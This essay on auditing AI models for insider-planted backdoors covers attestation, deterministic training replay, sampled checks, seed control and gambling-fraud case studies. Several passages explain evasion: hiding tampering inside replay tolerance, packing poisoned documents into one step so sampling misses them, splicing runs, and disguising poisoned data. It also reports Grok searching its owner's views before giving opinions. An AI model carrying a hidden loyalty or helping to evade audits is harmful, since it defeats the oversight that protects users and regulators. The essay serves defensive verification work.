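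Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Someone also has to examine the software in the protected area, because that software could report a false hash, just as a slot machine's checking software could. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors. Someone with such a key can forge reports. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which few outside hackers have but a developer with its own data center does. An auditor who relies on attestation to check the developer therefore also has to know who can open the servers.

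### Prompts, filters and routing

Even proof that a service uses the approved weights doesn't establish how the service will behave. Providers usually add a system prompt, instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A few sentences can change the model's tone, its politics or what it refuses to do. A single employee may be able to edit the prompt, as unauthorized changes at xAI showed. Many providers also use filters that block or replace some prompts and answers. Routing software may send different requests to different models, as ChatGPT began to do with GPT-5 in 2025. A developer could hide a backdoor in any of these without changing the weights.

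Black-box tests can detect some of these additions. Zhu and colleagues put hidden instructions into two models to make them ignore their safety rules. For each of 100 prompts, their test ranks one answer from the API against 100 from a trusted copy. Averaged over every possible share of affected requests, it detected the instructions 86% to 90% of the time, but it almost never detected when 8-bit quantized versions replaced the same two models. Mei and colleagues' test flagged a service that openly added its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. But instructions that matter only in rare situations, such as when a user asks about a particular politician, would probably leave most answers unchanged.

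An auditor therefore needs to approve the whole configuration, including the weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules and settings such as temperature. Nevada similarly counts any software that decides a wager as part of the control program. If the configuration runs in a protected area, attestation can cover all of it, but each attestation describes only the machine that produced it. If the routing software sends one customer's requests to another machine, the auditor's connection will still pass the check, so each customer's software has to check the attestation of the machine that answers it.

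A developer may also have good reasons to change a system prompt or filter quickly, for instance to stop a newly discovered misuse. If every change needed a new audit, the company would delay urgent fixes or run an unapproved system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the conditions under which each conclusion holds, having the conclusion lapse automatically when those conditions change, and using automated monitoring of the API and configuration between full audits.

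## Can a training run be checked like a software build?

Confirming that the public gets the approved model is of little use if the developer planted a backdoor in it during training. Software engineers look for this kind of tampering by rebuilding a program from its source and comparing the result with the released file. An auditor could similarly try to repeat a model's training run and check that it produces identical weights. The auditor would need to know everything that went into the run, find a way to make two runs with the same inputs match exactly, and pay for the computing time.

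### What the source of a model would include

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, says a model's behavior depends jointly on the training code, the data, the hyperparameters (settings such as how far each step may move the weights), the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools, the hardware, and the resulting weights. Everything except the weights is an input, so together the inputs play the role of source code. The strictest tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires publishing 17 components, but Hatta points out that someone who rebuilt a model from all of them might still get different weights.

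Developers also train models on human feedback, paying people to rate a model's answers. An auditor can replay the run with the recorded ratings but can't tell from them whether the developer told the raters to favor its own products.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own scored attempts at a task, so it generates much of its own training data. The auditor must either obtain every attempt or regenerate them all exactly. Regenerating them is difficult because developers often use one program to generate the attempts and another to train on them, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method for making these probabilities match bit for bit.

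### Why two runs from the same inputs differ

Computers round the numbers in a model after nearly every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

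A GPU, the type of chip that trains most models, splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units. In some programs each unit adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on small differences in timing. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further reasons why different chips give different results. Some calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips.

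The effect is small within a single step. *DASH* (2026) found that repeating one calculation of how to adjust the weights gave results that differed by around 0.0001. But each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in this way end with meaningfully different models.

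An auditor who expects honest runs to differ has to decide how much difference to accept, and a dishonest developer can try to hide a change within that margin.

### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can make training deterministic, so that the same setup gives exactly the same result every time, mainly by making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. The Chinese company DeepSeek has done this for a very large model, trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software for both training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted exact repetition for debugging and stability, but it would also help an auditor.

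Other reported slowdowns vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. In *EigenAI* (2026), deterministic matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, ran at 95–98% of the usual speed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites another version that lost about 20% of its speed. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights and found that deterministic training and record-keeping together increased the time by 13–50%, with a larger increase for longer inputs.

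Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* puts the overhead of deterministic settings at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model of similar size spread over eight GPUs. But it also reports that when engineers split individual layers of a model across several chips, as they often do with large models, these settings can cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64% to 89%.

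Deterministic training generally helps only an auditor who uses the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. Getting identical results on different hardware takes more resources.

### Replaying the whole run

The company Gensyn paid that higher cost to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes every type of chip add in the same order, round in the same way and treat extremely small numbers as zero. RepOps calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. Gensyn also published the data, the training code, the weights after every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or a recent Mac and compare the result bit for bit.

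Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs and ran about five times slower than it would have with well-optimized standard software. One ordinary computer could not repeat the whole run in a reasonable time, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people each check a part. The published weights divide the run's 80,957 steps into about 810 stretches that people could check independently. A backdoor could still have entered during any stretch that nobody has checked.

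RepOps is proprietary, so an auditor who replays a training step with it has to trust the library, much as someone who recompiles a program with the developer's compiler has to trust the compiler.

A replay also covers only the run that the developer declares. Gensyn changed the model's design after an earlier attempt became unstable partway through, which is normal in AI development. A dishonest developer could train many versions, declare only the one that suited them, and pass the replay.

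Most AI companies will not publish their data and weights, but an auditor could replay a run privately, at roughly the cost of the original training. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* describes how to find where the two runs diverged if their results differ. The developer and auditor each keep hashes of the weights throughout training, then compare the hashes from the midpoint. If those match, the runs diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They keep halving the range until they find the first step where the hashes differ. For a run as long as Open-1B's, this takes at most 17 comparisons, and a third party could then settle the dispute by replaying that one step.

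### Replaying a random sample

An auditor can avoid most of the computation of a full replay by replaying only some segments of the run. The developer first commits to the whole run by handing over hashes of the weights and data for every segment, and the auditor then chooses which segments to replay. In *SciCheck* (2026), the choice depends on a number that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, so the developer can't prepare only the segments the auditor will check.

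Suppose that a run has N segments, the developer altered k of them, and the auditor replays s at random. The chance that the auditor misses every altered segment is

C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the developer altered one segment in 1,000 and the auditor replays 50, this is 950/1,000, so the alteration escapes 95% of the time. It escapes about 60% of the time if the developer altered ten segments, and less than 1% of the time if they altered 100. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered segment, the auditor would have to replay 950 of the 1,000.

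A developer may need to alter only one segment. If they tamper with segment 400, segment 401 starts from the tampered weights and processes them correctly, so it and every later segment pass the check.

In earlier experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At 1,000 tokens each, they would take up about 5% of one step in a run like Open-1B's, which processed about 4.7 million tokens per step in its main phase. If the developer put them all in one step without declaring them, an auditor who replayed 1% of the steps would miss them 99% of the time. The auditor would miss them all only about 8% of the time if they were spread across 250 steps. A dishonest developer therefore has a reason to pack the documents together, although a model might forget examples that it saw in only one step.

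Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating replays on steps with unusual training records, such as a sudden change in the model's error. They tested this on 100-step runs in which they had tampered with five steps. With purely random choices, the auditor needed 37 replays for a 90% chance of picking a tampered step. Using the records reduced this to 12 when the tampering made steps four times as large as agreed, but raised it to 46 when the tampering skipped updates, because the records of those steps looked ordinary. The developer also supplies the records and could smooth them.

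A developer could also present segments from different runs as one continuous run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a "glue-ing" attack. Each segment would replay correctly by itself. With exact replay, the auditor can catch this by checking that the hash at the end of each segment equals the hash at the start of the next. Without exact replay, the auditor can check only that the weights at those two points are close.

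The auditor usually has to see the chosen segments' weights and data, which companies guard closely. One proposal is to rerun the segments in a data center that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this could be feasible in one to five years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning the work on computers cut off from any network. It also proposes collecting evidence with devices that copy the traffic between the developer's machines, so that the auditor would not have to rely entirely on the developer's records.

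### Proof of learning and proof of training data

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed an early form of sampled replay, called proof of learning, in 2021 and tested it on small image classifiers. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and the auditor replays the intervals in which the weights changed most. The replay won't match exactly, so the auditor accepts any result within a set margin. A 2023 analysis by Congyu Fang, Jia and others showed that this tolerance makes cheating possible. Xia and colleagues cite the analysis as a reason to demand exact matches, because a developer could make many small changes, each within the margin, that add up to a large one.

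Proof of training data, a method Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced in 2023, can check a training run without replaying it. A model briefly does better on text it has just seen, so weights saved during training should show traces of the declared data in the declared order. The check takes little enough computation that an auditor can run it on every segment. But traces of the declared data don't rule out extra data. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the method could not reliably detect added text, which is what an auditor looking for a planted backdoor most needs to find.

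Liu and Sharma's system checks every training step with a method that takes little compute, and replays a random 1% of steps. After each step, it multiplies the weights by a fixed table of numbers and stores a hash of the result, which should change if anyone alters the weights before the next step. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, the system almost always detected training text that had been added, removed or swapped in the amounts that earlier work suggests an attacker needs.

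Those tests spread the undeclared text evenly over the run, which gives a 1% replay many chances to find some of it. The recording program also runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble the program to make it hard to alter, and they assume the developer can't forge its output. That assumption is reasonable for checking research papers, but an auditor could not safely make it about a large AI company determined to cheat.

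### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation was correct without showing the numbers in it. The developer first commits to the data and weights, and anyone can then check the proof in seconds. But the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, which makes it very slow to produce.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the VeriLoRA system takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes a step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Training a large model from scratch takes far more steps, and each is far larger.

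These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, because they work with whole numbers and the developer has to convert the model's numbers first. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof doesn't usually hide the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a system that would avoid both problems, but have not built it. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, while the auditor's devices recorded the traffic between machines. Afterwards the developer would prove only that randomly chosen pieces of arithmetic agreed with the hashes and the recorded traffic. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working prototype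 would take about three years to build. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts architectures, both of which many leading models use. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each token.

Other researchers have designed proofs that require less computation because they establish a narrower claim. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses test questions, then proves how well that model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take about two minutes to prove. The developer can't swap in a different model or train on the questions, but the proof doesn't show how the model was made, and a model with hidden behavior set off by a rare trigger would pass.

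### Secure hardware

A protected area on a chip could attest that a particular training program had processed particular data. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown of less than 3% on one chip answering prompts. Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and the protection has to cover those exchanges too.

As with attestation of a model in use, the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know who can open the servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that governments checking on each other might not accept these chips, because a handful of companies design them. The researchers think chips designed for this kind of verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

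The table compares the most advanced demonstrations.

| Check | What it shows | Who can check | Added cost | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B, public replay | Replayed steps follow from the declared data, code and seed | Anyone | Training about 5 times slower | 1.61 billion weights, full run |
| ReplayAudit, sampled replay | The same, for sampled steps | An auditor allowed to see the weights and data | Training 13–50% slower, plus replay | 7 billion weights, 100 steps of fine-tuning |
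| Training Witnesses, fingerprints and 1% replay | No unexplained changes, with high probability | Anyone with the starting weights | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion weights |
| VeriLoRA, zero-knowledge proof | One step followed the declared calculation | Anyone | About 1,000 times the step | 13 billion weights, one step of fine-tuning |
| Secure hardware | An approved program ran | Anyone who trusts the chipmaker | Under 3% when answering prompts | A small model on one chip, not in training |

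### A perfect replay of a backdoored model

None of these checks would by itself reveal the white-box backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022, because the dishonest firm tampers only with the random numbers used in training. An auditor who repeated the training with the same random numbers would get the same backdoored model, bit for bit, and would conclude that the firm had trained it as declared.

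Zero-knowledge proofs have the same gap. According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), existing proofs of training show that a model came from the committed data and a random seed. The proofs don't show how the developer chose the seed.

Since no feasible test can tell the tampered numbers from honest ones, the auditor has to control where the numbers come from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

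- The auditor supplies the random numbers.
- The developer proves that it drew them fairly.
- Several parties generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one of them is honest.

The simplest method is for the auditor to supply a seed. The developer feeds it into a standard random number generator, whose code the auditor has read, and uses the output for the whole run. If the developer secretly used other numbers, a replay from the auditor's seed would give different weights. The developer could try to add code that turned the generator's output into the hidden pattern, but that code would have to contain the secret direction, and a reviewer could find it. The developer should also commit to its code and data before it learns the seed, so that it can't choose them to suit the seed.

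If an auditor supplies the seed, other people have to trust the auditor. The developer could instead take the seed from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times, and prove that it used the first number published after it committed to the code and data.

A coin-flipping protocol doesn't require trust in any one party. Suppose that the developer, the auditor and a regulator want a random number from 0 to 99:

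1. Each secretly picks a number, adds some random padding so that nobody can guess it, and publishes a hash of the two together.
2. Once all three hashes are public, each party reveals its number and padding, and the others check them against the hash.
3. They add the numbers and keep the last two digits.

If they picked 37, 82 and 15, the total is 134 and the result is 34. As long as one of them picked at random and kept the number secret, all 100 results are equally likely, whatever the other two did. The hashes stop anyone from changing their number after seeing the others. The last party to reveal could still refuse if it didn't like the result, so the rules should treat a refusal as a failed audit rather than allow a restart. A real protocol would use much longer numbers.

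Goldwasser and colleagues point out that proving the training was correct takes considerably more work than doing it. They think a more serious limit is that these remedies suit customers who specify the training method and rent only computing power. In that arrangement, fair random numbers and a verified run leave the supplier little room to cheat. But an AI company usually chooses the method, data and design itself, and could hide something in any of them.

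It is unclear how much this backdoor threatens language models, since no theorem shows that it would survive ordinary training. But once a developer has made its training deterministic, using a seed chosen by someone else takes almost no extra work, so an auditor has little reason not to insist on it.

### Why auditors still have to read the data

Replay also repeats any poisoned data that the developer has declared. Xia and colleagues say their system is not meant to catch such data. If the 250 malicious documents are in the committed data set, every step will replay perfectly and the model will still have the backdoor.

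Replaying a training run shows that the auditor has the right data. Without a replay, a developer could train on one data set and hand over a different, clean one. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, rating the training conversations gave the best lead to a secret loyalty, but that works only if the auditor receives the poisoned conversations. A full replay shows that any poisoned conversations that affected the weights are in the auditor's data set. The auditor then has to find them, perhaps among hundreds of millions of documents.

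Poisoned training data may not look suspicious. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), by Forethought, a research organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes how an attacker with access to a half-trained model might disguise the data. The attacker trains a copy of the model to be secretly loyal, compares its weights with the original's, and searches for innocent-looking text that pushes the original's weights in the same direction. The note suggests that companies treat data created during training with extra caution and use it only if they can trace and vet its origin.

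### Signatures, inventories and file formats

A finished model may pass through several companies and websites before anyone uses it. A developer can guard against tampering along the way by signing a hash of the model's files. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. But a company can also sign a model that already contains a backdoor, just as SolarWinds signed its backdoored update.

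An inventory lists the data sets, earlier models and software that went into a model. Two standard formats for software inventories, SPDX and CycloneDX, now include entries for models and data sets. If someone discovers that a public data set was poisoned, companies with good inventories can quickly identify which of their models used it. But the developer writes the inventory, and a dishonest developer could leave something out. A replay of the training run that used only the listed data would then produce different weights.

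Some model files can also compromise the computer that opens them. Many developers have saved models in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. A malicious file could take over an auditor's computer and falsify the test results. Hugging Face's safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a basic description of them. Some models also come with their own code, which the auditor needs to read before running. Whatever the format, an auditor should open an untrusted model on an isolated computer. These precautions don't affect a backdoor in the weights, which a safetensors file can still contain.

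### Integrity controls inside AI companies

Forethought's note argues that AI companies need controls of their own, because an outside audit has little value if someone inside can get around it. It recommends that companies:

- prevent anyone from replacing a widely used model, or its prompt, with a different one
- audit each model after training, with both black-box and white-box methods
- keep a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into training

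The author suspected in January 2026 that leading companies did only the audits. If so, an attacker could replace the audited model with a separate one trained or prompted to be secretly loyal, without needing to poison any data. The author also expects that audits and protection against swapping will not be enough in the long run without the record of training data, but calls the note rough and tentative. Companies may need to start on the record early, because building a system that captures all the data takes time.

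A tamper-proof record of a training run shows that nobody has changed an entry since it was made, but entries could still be missing. Replaying the run can reveal omissions, because if data that affected the weights isn't in the record, some step will fail to reproduce. If a company can't repeat its own training, both the company and its auditor have to trust that the record is complete.

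## Can certification survive a dishonest insider?

Hashes, records and replays protect the public only if the people who make and check them are honest, or if somebody else can catch them when they aren't. Gambling is a good place to look for evidence, because anyone who secretly controls a game can make money from it. In three American cases, the cheats were a company that operated machines, a technician who inspected them for the state, and a programmer who wrote the software for lottery draws.

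### American Coin: an operator that cheated players

American Coin ran gambling machines in and around Las Vegas in the 1980s. In 1989, Nevada regulators accused it of using video poker machines with altered chips that withheld the best hands, such as the royal flush. The company lost its license and paid a $1 million fine. Larry Volk, a programmer who had worked on the machines, was expected to be a key witness but was shot dead in 1990 before he could testify.

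Players had little chance of noticing that royal flushes were missing. In a common form of video poker, a skilled player gets one about once in 40,000 hands, and those wins make up about two percentage points of the payout. Measuring a shortfall that small from the overall payout takes a million plays or more. A tester who suspected the problem could count royal flushes instead. A fair machine has about a 5% chance of going 120,000 hands without one, and a machine playing ten hands a minute gets through that many in a little over eight days.

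Comparing the chips with an approved copy would be even faster. An operator who swapped a chip today would have to get past both the machine's self-check and an inspector's hash check. The Nevada Gaming Control Board dates the first version of Regulation 14 to July 1989, but the regulation's list of amendments doesn't link any rule to American Coin.

### Ron Harris: an inspector who cheated casinos

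Ron Harris worked for the Board in the early 1990s, looking for flaws in casino game software. The job gave him access to source code that manufacturers kept secret from almost everyone else. Between 1993 and 1995, he altered slot machines so that they paid out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence, and an accomplice collected the money. Harris reportedly tampered with the equipment the Board's inspectors used to check machines, so that the inspectors unknowingly installed his changes.

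Harris then turned to keno, a game in which players guess which numbers the machine will draw. He wrote a program that worked out what a keno game's random number generator would pick next. This time he didn't need to change the game, so the casino was still running the approved program, which would have passed any hash check.

The scheme failed when the accomplice, Reid McNeal, tried to collect a large keno prize at Bally's in Atlantic City. Casino executives found the win suspicious and called New Jersey's gaming investigators, who traced it to Harris. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison, and he served two.

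A second person who independently checked the inspectors' equipment could have caught Harris's slot machine fraud. His keno fraud relied on a random number generator that anyone with the source code could predict. Nevada's 2027 rule on cryptographic generators should remove that weakness from newly approved machines.

### Eddie Tipton: a programmer with too many jobs

The Multi-State Lottery Association (MUSL) runs games for lotteries across the United States. It also built computers for drawing winning numbers and sold them to several states. Eddie Tipton worked there from 2003 to 2015. According to CBS News, he was its security director only for his last two years, though news reports usually identify him by that title.

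His earlier work gave him plenty of opportunity. A *New York Times* profile, reprinted in *Artful Living*, describes him writing software, running network security and reviewing the security of lottery games in nearly three dozen states. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) adds that he built the software for Wisconsin's draw computers, helped deliver them, and sometimes had remote access to maintain them. He also attended some of Wisconsin's twice-yearly security audits.

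One of MUSL's accountants apparently saw that whoever wrote the program could set the numbers for any given day. Tipton told investigators that the accountant teased him about putting "secret numbers" into it, and that this gave him the idea.

The draw computers were supposed to work in two steps. A Geiger counter measured background radiation, which gave an unpredictable seed, and the Mersenne Twister turned that seed into winning numbers. Tipton added a file that checked three conditions before each draw:

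- It was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year.
- It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.
- It was after 8 p.m.

If all three conditions were met, the file calculated two seeds from facts Tipton knew instead of using the radiation reading. These facts included the range of numbers in the game, how many numbers the computer would draw and the computer's name.

The program counted days of the year, so the dates were May 27, November 23 and December 29 in ordinary years and one day earlier in leap years. Some accounts give only the ordinary-year dates, but one of the rigged Wisconsin draws took place on November 22, 2008, a leap year.

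Tipton still couldn't narrow a draw to a single set of numbers. Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery* explains that the rigged seed left only a few hundred possible results for the Hot Lotto game on December 29, 2010, instead of the usual 10,939,383. Tipton set a test computer to the date and time of a coming draw, ran the program repeatedly and wrote down the results. If there were 300 possible results, a player who bought all 300 combinations would be almost certain to win. In an honest draw, the same tickets would have had about one chance in 36,000.

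### Why the tests missed three days a year

Each of the three dates falls on a Wednesday or a Saturday in about two years out of seven. A game with draws on those two days therefore averaged fewer than one rigged draw a year, out of 104.

A larger sample would not have helped much. If a laboratory collects 51 million draws on a Tuesday afternoon, they all have the same date, and the rigged routine never runs. The formula for random testing assumes independent tests, but the whole session counts as a single test of a trigger that depends on the date.

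Even on a rigged date, the numbers came from an ordinary algorithm, so each draw would have looked random on its own, but results would have repeated unusually often. A rigged draw had 300 possible results, so a tester who set the clock to 9 p.m. on a rigged date would have had an even chance of seeing a repeat within about 21 draws, compared with about one in 50,000 in an honest Hot Lotto game. Testing every evening of the year would have required only about 365 short sessions, but the tester would first have had to suspect that the date mattered.

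None of the three conditions in Tipton's software depended on a security audit, although Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Lottery Machines*, took an early news report to mean that the software gave non-random results only after the audit. Unlike Volkswagen's software, Tipton's did not need to recognize a test, because an ordinary test was very unlikely to fall on one of Tipton's evenings.

### Did the laboratory examine the rigged file?

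Accounts differ on whether the program the laboratory approved contained Tipton's routine. If the laboratory read the routine and approved it, source review failed. If it approved a clean program and the lotteries ran a different one, the failure came after certification.

The best evidence is a file comparison by Herb Delahanty, a consultant who had previously worked for the Wisconsin Lottery. He found that the QVRNG.DLL file on the state's old draw computers differed from the version in the code that MUSL would have submitted for outside verification. Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal*, an Associated Press report based on Iowa court documents, also states that the unauthorized code was added after a security firm had verified the generator. Sophos, a computer security company, described two extra pieces of code in the file.

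Robert Rhodes, a friend of Tipton's who claimed one of the prizes, told investigators how Tipton had described the switch to him. Tipton said he compiled the code in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online, and managed to put in his own file, with exactly the same size and checksum as the real one. This account is secondhand, and Rhodes was cooperating with prosecutors when he gave it, so the details are less reliable than the file comparison.

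The magazine profile seems to suggest the opposite. By Tipton's account, he inserted the code only once, and machines containing it went out across the country after Gaming Laboratories International had approved "the code". This could mean that the laboratory approved the rigged file, or that it approved the program as a whole and Tipton's file was in the copies MUSL shipped afterwards. Only the second reading fits the Wisconsin evidence.

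The laboratory therefore probably never saw the rigged file. This is not certain, because Delahanty relied partly on his knowledge of how MUSL normally submitted its programs. It is also unclear when the file reached Wisconsin. The computers arrived in 2004, and a lottery employee remembered Tipton updating their software in late 2007, shortly before the first rigged draw there. There is weak evidence that the file arrived with that update, since draws on November 23, 2005, and May 27, 2006, also met the date conditions but are not among the four that Delahanty identified. However, his list also omits two qualifying dates in 2011 and 2012, so it may just reflect the period that prosecutors were investigating.

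If Rhodes's account is right, the weak point was the compilation. An auditor watching by video can see what someone types but can't tell which files are already on the computer. Two different files can have the same size, and a simple checksum is easy to forge. If a laboratory had compiled the reviewed source itself and given a cryptographic hash of the result directly to the Wisconsin Lottery, the state could have discovered the switch by comparing hashes, without trusting MUSL. The rigged file stayed in use for years, so either nobody made such a comparison or the comparison was too weak.

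A reviewer who had received the right file would have had a good chance of spotting the routine. Investigators described the part they found in only 21 lines, and Tipton had not disguised it. The check for day 327 of the year would have stood out because a program that draws lottery numbers has no obvious reason to include one.

### A voice on a recording

Tipton himself bought the winning ticket for the $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot in December 2010, at a convenience store in Des Moines. MUSL employees weren't allowed to play, so he gave the ticket to Rhodes. Lawyers then tried to claim the prize for a trust in Belize without naming the buyer. Iowa's rules did not allow anonymous claims, so the lottery refused to pay and asked the state to investigate.

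The investigation had stalled by October 2014, when Iowa released the store's recording. Several people who had worked with Tipton recognized him. In A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022), the prosecutor, Rob Sand, recalled that they all knew him by his voice rather than his appearance. Terry Rich, who ran the Iowa Lottery, also told Radio Iowa that the audio gave Tipton away, and that he was "just really unlucky" to have bought the ticket in that store.

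To explain how he had done it, prosecutors at his 2015 trial suggested he had used a USB drive to install a rootkit, a program that hides itself and can later delete itself. The Associated Press's *How lottery insider allegedly fixed jackpots* (2015) notes that nobody found any trace of one. The jury convicted him anyway, and Courthouse News reported that an appeals court upheld the tampering charge on circumstantial evidence. Forgrave writes that the rootkit theory was wrong.

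Investigators found the real method because Wisconsin had kept its old computers. According to Sand, every other MUSL computer from that period that they located had been routinely wiped. Delahanty used Wisconsin's machines to recreate the conditions of the four suspect draws and got exactly the winning numbers. In a game with about 14 million combinations, even one match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017. He later sued Iowa, saying the state had pressured him into the plea, but the recreated draws don't depend on his confession.

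The FBI had come close to uncovering the fraud in 2006, when it looked into Tipton's brother Tommy, who was trying to exchange large bundles of new banknotes. Tommy said he had won the Colorado lottery and a friend had claimed the prize for him, and the agents closed the case. They did not know that Tipton had written the program that drew the numbers. A decade later, investigators checked about 45,000 winning tickets against Tipton's friends and phone records and found several more matches. Lotteries could run checks like that routinely.

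The delay also led the Supreme Court of Iowa to rule, in *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton* (2017), that the state had brought its charges over the 2010 jackpot too late. Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* notes that the ruling covered only that draw, and Tipton still received a sentence of up to 25 years under his plea deal. But penalties deter an insider less if the deadline for charges can pass before anyone finds the fraud.

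### How often testing made the discovery

| Case | Who was trusted | What failed | What exposed the fraud | Relevant rules since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Coin | The operator | Machines in use ran altered chips | Examination of the chips; a programmer was a key witness | Self-checks and hashes on request |
| Harris | A state technician | No independent check caught his changes | A suspicious keno claim | Peer review at private laboratories; cryptographic generators from 2027 |
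| Tipton | A programmer who also handled updates and audits | Draw computers ran an unapproved file | An anonymous claim, a familiar voice and a stored computer | New draw equipment, software and cameras; more separation of duties |

Only the changes in the last row are known to be a response to the case. Iowa's lottery chief announced them for MUSL in April 2015.

Two older frauds came to light much as Harris's did. In 1980, the announcer of a Pennsylvania lottery game had most of the balls weighted so that the draw would produce only fours and sixes, and unusual betting on those numbers alerted the authorities. In 2002, a programmer at a company that processed racing bets altered wagers for his friends. The fraud was discovered after a long shot won the Breeders' Cup Classic, leaving one of those friends the sole winner of a $3 million pool.

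In four of these five cases, a suspicious claim or betting pattern started the investigation. It is less clear what first led regulators to American Coin's machines. Forensic work was decisive in Tipton's case, but only after a witness gave investigators a name.

Five famous frauds are a poor basis for estimating a detection rate. If a laboratory finds a hidden routine before approving a machine, the manufacturer withdraws it and few people hear about it. Undiscovered frauds are missing too. When A&E asked Sand whether lottery scams were still going undetected, he answered, "How do we know what we don't know?" The cases do show that a certified system can stay rigged for years and that payments often expose the fraud, but a secretly loyal AI model might never produce a payment to trace.

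### Changes to Grok that users noticed

The AI company xAI has also had trouble with an insider. On May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that early that morning someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

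In July 2025, users noticed that when they asked a new version, Grok 4, for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had written about them. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found no instruction to do so in the prompt. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the prompt.

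If that explanation is right, nobody planted the behavior, and reviewing changes to the prompt would not have prevented it. Users discovered it because Grok displayed its searches, and they noticed the May change because the answers were plainly out of place. A subtler instruction could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Who tests the testers

A laboratory can also be dishonest, or reluctant to upset a customer. Since 2012, Nevada has had rules for the private laboratories that certify its gaming machines. A laboratory may not own a stake in any manufacturer or operator, or help to design the products it tests. It must also be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. Accreditation is evidence that a laboratory works carefully, but it doesn't rule out a dishonest employee.

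Laboratories must also run background checks on employees, have staff review one another's work, and use their own employees for testing unless the Board's chair agrees otherwise. Someone who recently worked for a manufacturer may not test products they worked on there until they have been at the laboratory for a year. If a manufacturer tries to influence a laboratory improperly, the laboratory must tell the Board immediately. The Board may enter a laboratory's premises at any time.

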